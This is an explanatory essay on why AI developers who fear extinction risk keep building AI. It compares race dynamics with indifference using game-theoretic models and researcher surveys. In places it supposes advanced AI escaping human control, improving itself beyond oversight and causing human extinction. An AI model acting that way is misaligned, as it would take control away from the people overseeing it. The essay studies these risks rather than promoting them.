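# Why Worried AI Researchers Keep Building AI, and Whether Competition or Indifference Explains It

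## The question and the two explanations

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Some of the people building it think it could escape human control and cause human extinction. According to NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It*, the chief executives of all three companies agreed in 2023 that this risk belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have built far more capable systems since. Researchers call a person's estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe P(doom). Here, a "worried researcher" is someone who works on AI and thinks it has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

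The gap between what these people believe and what they do drew wide attention in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger publicly backed him but did not resign. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He thinks the immediate risk from current models is low but fears later superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* quotes him as writing, "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence."

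Others in the field have given similar numbers. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 25% for things going "really, really badly", a wider category than extinction. None of these figures is based on measurement. When people inside a laboratory say 10%, they may mean that they are deeply unsure about something without precedent.

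Some sceptics suspect that the warnings are advertising. They think frightening talk makes AI look powerful and worth investing in, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to sell shares to the public soon. If the sceptics are right, there is little to explain about why researchers who sound worried keep building AI. Coxon denied that the warnings are advertising, and he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. That is decent evidence that he means what he says, but weaker evidence about the colleagues who stayed and kept their shares.

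### Two things to explain

"Why does AI development continue?" can mean why a researcher who thinks AI may well kill everyone builds it anyway. It can also be a question about the whole field, where the worried researcher's reasons may hardly matter, because AI would go on improving even if Hubinger left tomorrow.

Competition is the usual explanation for why a worried researcher keeps building AI. In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Coxon compared the companies' position to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. In this comparison, a company sees a rival carrying the ring, decides that neither it nor any political action can stop the rival, and concludes that it must build the technology first and do so safely. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026, when it removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development if it could not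 control the risks. According to Prothom Alo, the company argued that pausing alone would leave less cautious rivals to dominate the industry.

Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, gave a similar account, speaking for himself. In Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade"*, he attributes the companies' conduct to "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible developers are racing them. A company would have commercial incentives even without rivals, because it would still want to sell its product.

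For the field as a whole people often give a different answer, which is that most of those who do the work are not moved by extinction risk. This indifference takes several forms:

- Some have never met the argument.
- Some reject it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once likened the worry to one about overpopulation on Mars, a remark that Parmy Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, recalls.
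- Some accept it and carry on as before. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, observed that people are often intellectually convinced but have not integrated the belief into their behaviour.
- A few do not mind. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview about AI researchers' motives, mentions a small group who are indifferent to whether humans or AIs end up running things, or who would even prefer the AIs.

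Coxon's resignation post gives both explanations, one for each of his former employers. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes well and are "locked in a race to get there first". RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (2026) reproduces the passage. He is only one witness and is arguing for a position, but he worked at both companies.

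### The explanations as counterfactuals

Both explanations are loose as they stand, and they become easier to test when put as claims about what would happen if something changed.

According to the race explanation, development continues because each developer expects its rivals to go on if it stops, though all of them might prefer that everyone stopped, so worried builders would stop if they had firm assurance that their rivals would too. According to the indifference explanation, development continues because most people who do the work are not moved by extinction risk, so the field would go on even if every worried person stopped.

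Talk about a race is not enough to establish the race explanation. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters" (both quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Someone who thinks this way might welcome a Chinese pause and still keep building. An outside observer sees the same behavior from people who race to win and people who race because they have no way to stop. The fact that people are hurrying also doesn't show that they benefit from it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good for the racers, even on selfish grounds.

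The race test also has to specify how long the stop would last, because the answer can depend on it. A chief executive might gladly stop for a year or two of safety work if every competitor did the same, but still refuse a permanent ban because he wants what AI could bring. He also has to believe that his competitors would really stop. According to NDTV, some in the industry fear that rivals would secretly break even a mutual agreement.

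NDTV gives three reasons why AI builders continue: they are in a race with rivals, the benefits justify the risk, and nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. Only the first depends on competition. A researcher who holds either of the other two would have reason to continue even if there were only one AI company.

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, doubts that there is a trap. *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, had given the usual race explanation, that everyone might privately agree the rush is madness, yet nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all domains.) Barnett replied with a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which society should speed up AI until the extra economic growth no longer justifies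 the extra chance of extinction. Unlike a factory that dumps its waste on people downstream, an AI company could not leave extinction to others, because its founders and engineers would die too, and the benefits of AI would also spread widely. Barnett argued that each company's private calculation therefore already includes much of society's. On his account, companies choose different speeds because they estimate the risk and the benefit differently, and the appearance of a race is "epistemic, not game-theoretic". This is a version of the indifference explanation in which the people who seem indifferent have weighed the risk and the benefit and reached a different conclusion.

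Barnett is right that builders share the danger, but they can also expect rewards that most people cannot. A founder who accepts a 10% chance of death in return for enormous wealth imposes the same 10% on billions of people who get no such return. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) makes this point and treats it separately from competition. The expected personal harm from taking the risk can be small next to the personal benefit, even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future. Coordination problems make that harm seem smaller still, since others may take the risk anyway. The first mechanism applies even to a builder who has no rivals and understands the risk.

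The two explanations can both be true. Suppose a field has 1,000 workers, of whom 200 are worried. Each of the 200 would stop if everyone else did, but the other 800 would keep building even if the 200 stopped, because they see no reason to stop. The 200 therefore never get the assurance that would lead them to stop, and they are right to expect others to carry on because the 800 are indifferent.

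That example treats workers as interchangeable, which makes the indifference explanation look stronger than it may be. Marks says that belief in extinction risk is especially common among the most senior developers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* points out that people concerned with AI safety keep founding AI companies and leading investment in them; most of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in one early round came from rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities that took up AI risk early. If the 200 include the founders and the best researchers, their departure might slow the field considerably without halting it. The indifference explanation therefore has a weak form, that the field would continue at some pace without them, and a strong form, that it would continue at much the same pace. The weak form is hard to doubt, but the strong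 form needs evidence about how easily companies replace people.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

Arguments about races borrow a few terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, two bakers, Ana and Ben, have shops on the same street, and each decides whether to open on Sundays. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything she cares about, such as money, rest and a clear conscience. The table gives Ana's payoffs in two versions of the game. Ben's are the same with the roles swapped.

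| What happens | Ana's payoff, first version | Ana's payoff, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Both shut | 3 | 3 |
| Ana opens, Ben shuts | 4 | 2 |
| Ana shuts, Ben opens | 1 | 1 |
| Both open | 2 | 2 |

In the first version, opening alone lets Ana take Ben's customers. If Ben shuts, she gets 4 by opening and 3 by shutting. If Ben opens, she gets 2 by opening and 1 by shutting. Opening is therefore her dominant strategy, the choice that leaves her better off whatever Ben does. The same is true for Ben, so both open and get 2, though each would get 3 if both shut. Both opening is an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each have an incentive to inform on the other.

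Now suppose that the bakers are friends, and that neither enjoys taking customers from the other on a day of rest. The payoff for opening alone drops from 4 to 2 and nothing else changes. Each baker now wants to do whatever the other does, so both shutting and both opening are equilibria. This game is called a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to do.

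The race explanation can fit either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but assurance is enough only in the stag hunt, where Ana will cooperate if she is sure that Ben will. In the prisoner's dilemma, being sure that Ben will shut gives her a reason to open, so she needs an enforceable contract that binds them both (unless her own choice is evidence about his, which decision theorists debate). A worried developer in a prisoner's dilemma might sincerely support a treaty and still break an informal agreement. If worried developers would stop once their rivals promised to, they are in something like a stag hunt.

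The odds of disaster and the value of winning determine which game AI development resembles, and it may resemble neither. Grace gives the example of eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because hardly anyone would gain from it, whatever others did. If advanced AI is bad enough for the person who builds it, spreading good information could achieve most of what coordination would. People who kept building it would then be mistaken or have unusual values, which would be a case of indifference without a race.

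### Capabilities work and abstention

Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more. Coxon's work on pretraining was a clear example. Pretraining is the first large phase of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. Hubinger and Marks work on safety. Abstention means refusing capabilities work or leaving it, so a colleague who moved from pretraining to a safety team would be abstaining. Coxon went further and left the industry, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports.

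Whether that colleague would have changed much is disputed, because the two kinds of work are hard to separate. A technique that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it easier to control and also easier to sell. According to Asianet Newsable, Marks describes the industry's tentative plan as developing AI that can align its successors better than humans can align today's systems, which makes a more capable AI part of the safety programme.

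Safety work can also draw people into capabilities work. Coxon, for example, joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, and then worked on pretraining there. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, claims that dozens of its staff do capabilities work because they think it is good for the world that Anthropic is at the frontier, though the figure is his own. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked interviewees what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Common answers included support for the leading AGI companies and the race that resulted, but the interviewees reached no consensus.

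Some people think it is right to abstain from this work whatever the effects. The executive director of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, wrote in the discussion of *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* that every actor has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whether or not everyone else refrains. For a researcher who holds this view, neither explanation affects whether to quit. For one who judges by results, the two explanations point to different obstacles. If the race explanation is right, a refusal by one person or one company may help rivals get ahead, and a promise to stop when the others stop could be worth more than stopping now. If the indifference explanation is right, most of the workforce would keep working even if every worried researcher kept a promise to stop.

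## When competition gives a worried developer reason to build

A developer who thinks AI may kill everyone has to decide whether a rival's plan to build it is a reason to build it too. In her 2022 essay, Grace worked through three small games in which the answer depends on the chance of doom. In each game, two players, here called Alice and Bob, choose at the same time whether to build.

In the arms race, a player who builds weapons loses one unit, and a player who ends up with more weapons than the other takes ten units from them. If Alice builds alone, she has a net gain of 9 and Bob loses 10. If both build, neither gets ahead and each loses 1. Whatever Bob does, Alice does better by building, since she gets 9 instead of 0 if he doesn't build and −1 instead of −10 if he does. The same is true for Bob, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

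In the suicide race, the world ends if anyone builds, and everyone loses ten units. Each builder also spends one unit on building. If Bob builds, Alice gets −10 by holding back and −11 by building too, so his decision gives her no reason to build.

In the safety-or-suicide race, building causes doom only with probability p. If the world survives, the players divide their possessions as in the arms race. Grace analyzed this game for a 50% chance of doom, and the last column of the table extends the analysis to any p.

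| What happens | Alice's payoff in the arms race | In the suicide race | With a 50% chance of doom | With chance of doom p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Alice builds | 9 | −11 | −1 | 9 − 20p |
| Only Bob builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 | −1 − 10p |

If Alice builds alone, she loses 1 for certain, gains 10 with probability 1 − p and loses another 10 with probability p. Her expected payoff is −1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 9 − 20p. If only Bob builds, she loses 10 whether he takes it from her or his AI kills her. If both build, each loses 1 for certain and another 10 with probability p, and neither has an advantage over the other if they survive.

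Alice's best choice depends on two comparisons:

- If Bob holds back, building gives her 9 − 20p and holding back gives her 0. Building is better when p is below 0.45.
- If Bob builds, building gives her −1 − 10p and holding back gives her −10. Building is better when p is below 0.9.

The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 0.45. Between 0.45 and 0.9 it is a stag hunt, in which Alice wants to do whatever Bob does. Above 0.9 she should hold back even if he builds. (All this supposes that her choice tells her nothing about his.)

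With these payoffs, someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% or 20% is in a prisoner's dilemma and would not stop even if Bob promised to. But Grace made the numbers up, and she points out that human extinction is not ten times as bad as the cost of some research. The thresholds change a lot when the numbers do.

### How bad doom has to be

Ikaxas (2026), in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, put letters in place of the numbers. Ikaxas is the pen name of a philosophy teacher who posted the essay in August on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of arguing about AI risk. Let W be the value of winning the race with an aligned AI and D the value of doom, which is negative, so that |D| is its size. If neither side builds, both get 0. Building costs nothing. Alice then prefers to hold back alongside Bob when building alone has a negative expected value:

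(1 − p)W − p|D| < 0

Moving the second term across gives p|D| > (1 − p)W, and collecting the terms in p gives

p > W / (W + |D|)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. In Grace's game, doom is as bad as winning is good, so the threshold would be 50%, but building also subtracts one unit from the builder's payoff, which lowers the threshold to 45%.

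Ikaxas was answering Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who had argued that deterrence fails for AGI unless P(doom) is "well north of 50%". Ash wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that in the safety movement's view, building AGI is the same as using it. On Ash's argument, a rival who builds AGI in secret and manages to align it has already won. According to the formula, though, a threshold of 50% is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good. The cost of losing is not in the formula, because Alice cannot lose to a rival who is holding back.

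Ash's worry about secrecy also matters because, in a stag hunt, Alice wants to hold back only if Bob does, and she can't be certain that he will. Suppose that p is 20%, and that the payoffs are 1 for winning, -1 for losing and -9 for doom. If Bob holds back, Alice's expected payoff is -1 if she builds and 0 if she holds back. If Bob builds, it is -1.8 if she builds and -2.6 if she holds back. She should therefore hold back if she is more than 44% sure that he will. If losing to Bob would be as bad as doom, holding back while he builds would leave her worse off by 4 instead of 0.8, and she would need to be 80% sure. Fear of losing can thus make the required trust very hard to get, even though it does not turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Ikaxas also quotes, expected arms control around superintelligence to be unstable for this sort of reason, because he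 thought it would be too easy and too tempting for one side to break out.

Breaking out may not work, though. In both Grace's game and Ikaxas's, someone who builds alone is certain to build it first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how specially designed chips could help countries keep agreements about AI, allows that a cheat might lose the race that follows. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, then cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 times the chance of winning. That exceeds 1 only if the chance of winning is above 74%.

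The value of winning is harder to settle. One commenter on Ikaxas's post objected that winning could be as good as doom is bad, or better, since the winner might direct the resources of the whole reachable universe. The commenter first set this aside, on the grounds that people in power don't reason that way, but then noticed a more ordinary version. For an individual, getting advanced AI soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less indefinitely. If the gain from winning is as large as the loss from doom, the threshold is 50%. If it is twice as large, the threshold is 67%. Ikaxas answered that most government officials don't take life extension into account but conceded that the heads of AI companies very well might. That is a large concession because they are the people deciding whether to build. Two executives who both put P(doom) at 25% could be in different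 games if they value winning differently, with one ready to stop if the others do and the other ready to stop only under an enforceable contract.

Executives' statements give some evidence about which game they think they are in. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. Hassabis's answer fits that reading well, but Amodei's also fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust without enforcement is not enough to sustain a pause.

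*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is also a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, because the dangers of racing are so great. The opposite framing, a prisoner's dilemma, is common and appears in the title of a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. A payoff table cannot settle the disagreement, because whoever draws it up must first decide how bad doom is.

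The pattern of three ranges is less arbitrary than the numbers, since Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found something similar in a much richer model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, and either can pause and start again. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's AI passes this threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria, and if it is high, only the safe pace is an equilibrium. The firms care only about profit, so mutual restraint doesn't require them to be public-spirited. The safe pace is easier to sustain when they can see each other's progress, because a firm that can hide its newest systems for a while can build a bigger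 lead before its rival responds.

### A rival who is not worried

Now suppose the players disagree about the danger, with Alice putting the chance of doom at 60% and Bob putting it at 1%. If Alice holds back, Bob expects 8.8 from building in Grace's game and 0 from holding back. If Alice builds, he expects −1.1 from building and −10 from holding back, so he builds whatever she does. Alice would gladly hold back if Bob did too, but since he will build, she expects −7 from building and −10 from holding back, so she also builds.

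Indifference can create a race in this way, as in the earlier example of 200 worried workers and 800 unworried ones. Alice would say that AI development continues because of the race, and that would accurately describe her own motives, but the race exists because Bob isn't worried. If someone persuaded him that the risk is 60%, both would be in a stag hunt and could stop together. Persuading Alice that the risk is above 90% would take her out of the race but leave Bob in it.

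In Grace's game, Bob could agree to stop without changing his mind about the danger, because mutual restraint gives him 0 and mutual building gives him −1.1. But her game leaves out everything good that AI might do apart from beating a rival. Suppose an AI that goes well also gives each builder 5 units in new medicines and economic growth. Bob's estimate of mutual building rises to about 3.9, so he now prefers it to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this deadlock. No promise from Alice would make Bob want to stop, since he would build even without her as a rival. Ikaxas notes that the race can become a deadlock at low values of P(doom) if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing.

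Once Alice is sure that Bob will build, making doom worse doesn't change her choice. If she holds back, his AI might kill her. In these games, building leaves her chance of doom the same, so doom drops out of the comparison and she only has to weigh the cost of building against how bad it would be to lose to him. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this cancellation central to its account of the AGI race. The cancellation explains how someone can be sincerely terrified of a technology and still work on it at full speed.

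Alice may also race against a rival who is as worried as she is. With a 60% chance of doom, she breaks even in Grace's game when there is a 50% chance that Bob will hold back. If she suspects that he is probably unworried, she builds. If he suspects the same of her, he builds too, and two people who would both have stopped end up racing.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would each rather stop if the other stops, but neither can rule out that its rival is a "crazy type" that never will. A rival who sincerely thought the risk was tiny would behave the same way. Stopping is permanent, and a firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low, every equilibrium ends in certain disaster, even if both firms are reasonable. At moderate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When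 trust is high, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever.

They found a case in which better monitoring does harm. If a firm can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for the rival to go first. At moderate levels of trust, this temptation to wait can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early. If detection is faster still, that equilibrium returns.

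A developer's position in the race also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) works out how bad a catastrophe must be before each of two countries would join a moratorium out of self-interest. That threshold rises with the country's chance of losing the race, so the country that is behind has to fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will hold back. People seem to behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and found that falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. The players risked only their own position, though, not everyone's lives.

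### More rivals, and how much care they take

In Grace's games, developers choose only whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which everyone builds and chooses how careful to be. Each of n teams has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's succeeds, and 0 in a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

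Suppose that teams don't know how skilled anyone is, including themselves, and that skill varies between 0 and some maximum μ. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it. Against this, it has added to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

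s = μ / (e × n)

and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. Take μ = 1 and full enmity. Two teams will each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%, and with five teams it is 80%. With half the enmity, two teams choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero, though with five it is still 60%. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make things worse. When two fully hostile teams know their own skill, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

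The model is limited as an account of worried developers because, with no information about skill, all the teams choose the same level of safety. None of them can argue that it should win to keep a careless team from winning. Marks's remark about less responsible developers is such an argument. A team that accepted this argument would want to win even if it had no enmity, because it would expect the careless team's AI to end in disaster.

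Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also let the number of firms vary in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes doom less likely but delays AGI. As more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms still race.

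In a summary her university published (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe someone else causes, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. The logic is the same as in Alice's case, except that nobody has to be unworried, and the race would go on even if every firm knew that AGI was a bad bet. The economists think this may explain why some company leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them.

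According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down as well. Gan (2026) is less hopeful about what one firm can achieve alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs during a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

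Gan attributes the gap in risk to two forces. A faster lab has a better chance of winning the market, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Removing the contest for the market first closes over 90% of the gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so the result shows how strong competition would have to be for labs that fully understood the danger to race that fast. Labs that thought the danger was negligible might go just as fast without competition, because in the model an earlier payoff is worth more than a later one.

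### When holding back is better even if the rival builds

Alice had reason to build against Bob because of what she would lose if his AI succeeded. In Grace's game that loss is 10, the same as if his AI kills her. Suppose the loss is L instead. If Bob builds, holding back gives Alice −(1 − p)L − 10p, and building gives her −1 − 10p, so she should build only if (1 − p)L is greater than 1. When L is 10, this holds for any p below 0.9, as before. When L is 2, it holds only for p below 0.5. When L is 1 or less, she should never build if Bob does.

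So it matters a great deal whether a rival's victory would be catastrophic or just disappointing. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that electricity, cars and computers made some people rich but hardly changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. AI would be different if one system crossed a threshold, improved itself overnight and left everyone else far behind. But then, the essay argues, nobody would have time to check the system between one level of ability and the next, and doom would be likely. If such an AI did stay under control, it would produce so much wealth that any winner who wasn't a sadist could afford to be generous. One of Ikaxas's commenters similarly argued that a rival who won would be unlikely to wipe out the losers and might share many of their values.

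Grace reports that friends usually reply that a rival might lock in a foolish or nasty version of its values, and that with the whole future at stake, even a slightly better winner could justify racing. For someone who believes this, L is very large. The position is coherent, but it rests on a confident judgement about how much worse the rival's values would be.

A second builder may also increase the danger, a possibility that Grace's simple games exclude. Suppose L is 2 and Bob's AI alone has a 30% chance of causing doom. Alice's expected loss is then 4.4 if she holds back. If the risk stays at 30% when she joins in, her expected loss from building is 4, so she should build. But if her joining in adds haste and raises the risk to 40%, that loss rises to 5 and she should hold back.

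In an exchange with another commenter, Ikaxas considered a related possibility. The original model assumes that only the winner's AI matters, because an aligned AI that arrives first can prevent any later one from doing harm. If a loser's AI could also cause doom, there would be a range of risk in which nobody should build, whatever the other side does. In the extreme case, each AI has its own independent chance p of being misaligned, and either one is enough to kill everyone. By building against Bob, Alice avoids a loss of W in the cases where his AI works, but she adds a chance p of doom in those same cases. She should therefore hold back if p|D| is greater than W. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, she should hold back at any p above 11%. The stag hunt shrinks to the range between 10% and 11%, and above it a rival's building gives a worried developer no reason to build.

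Safety work can also make a rival's AI safer. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and tried it on a case that seems to favor racing. In this case, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre outcome. Alice would handle an aligned AI perfectly, while Bob has a 5% chance of spoiling it. Bob puts all his effort into capabilities. Alice has a 50% chance of building AGI first if she does the same, and no chance if she puts all her effort into safety. Half of her safety work carries over to Bob's AI.

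In this model Alice should still put everything into safety. A rough calculation shows why, if we count a very good future as 1 and anything else as 0, and take half of full safety to mean an even chance that the AI is aligned. If both race, the future goes well at most 86% of the time, whoever wins. If Alice works only on safety, Bob wins, but his AI is aligned half the time. The future then goes well 95% of the time when his AI is aligned and at most 86% of the time when it isn't, which averages about 90%. Alice is therefore better off giving up any chance of winning. This result depends on how much of her safety work Bob uses, and if he ignored all of it she would gain nothing. Grace claims only that the model is better than the intuitions that favour racing, not that it is good.

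In a 2023 article for Time, Katja Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint and that he himself could sprint more carefully than Bob. Whether he should sprint depends on how much safer it is to go slowly, how bad it is to come second, and how others will respond.

Developers who are racing may be wrong to think it is in their interest. Grace illustrated this in April 2026 with a "Trojan horse race", in which several cities haul large wooden horses through their gates, each trying to get one inside before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and a city can't find out what is in its own horse by watching its neighbours pull. Grace thinks this matters because developers use the race to justify imposing great risks on other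 people and giving up on persuading their rivals to slow down. Both justifications depend on going fast being in each developer's interest. If it isn't, the rivals are making a mistake, and somebody might be able to talk them out of it.

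## What AI workers believe about extinction risk

Whether anyone could talk AI developers out of a race depends partly on what they already believe. Imagine four engineers on the same team, all unmoved by extinction risk but for different reasons:

- Ravi has never met the argument that advanced AI could kill everyone, except in films.
- Maria knows the argument and rejects it, because she expects AI systems to remain tools that people can switch off.
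- Tom thinks the argument could be right but puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, which he would accept for the sake of new medicines.
- Wen puts the chance at 10% and goes to work as usual.

A good article might be enough to worry Ravi, and new evidence about how AI systems behave might persuade Maria or Tom. Wen already believes what campaigners want people to believe, so hearing about the risk again would probably not change what she does. She might stop, though, if her colleagues promised to stop when she did.

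Surveys tend not to distinguish people who have studied extinction risk from people who haven't. Ravi, if asked for the probability of extinction, has to think of a number on the spot, and he may say 5% because it sounds like a cautious way of saying "probably not". A colleague who has studied the question for ten years may also say 5%.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Katja Grace led all four surveys, which went to people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences and journals. According to Fortune (2026), the typical respondent among the 738 who took part in 2022 gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. The wording evidently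 affected the answers, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall.

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 authors from six venues instead of two. The main question asked for the probability that AI advances would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high numbers.

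Another question asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of machines outperforming humans, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). IFLScience reports that 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. When AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, between 41% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. The typical answer was 5% both in a version limited to the next 100 years and in the version with no time limit.

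AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, describes the survey in detail. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after it removed people invited by mistake. The median estimate was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The percentiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* show that a quarter gave 1% or less.

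| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median date for machines to outperform people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The median's doubling from 5% to 10% may reflect only a small change of opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the median reaches 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. That share was already between 41% and 51% in 2023, so the median could have doubled even if no more than one researcher in ten had changed their mind. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

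The dates in the last column are also less firm than they look. They estimate when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the median answer in the 2024 survey was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. In the 2023 survey the gap was 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites that gap as an example of how much framing matters. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another half-century to do every job. If researchers' answers about timing depend this much on the wording, their answers about extinction deserve caution too.

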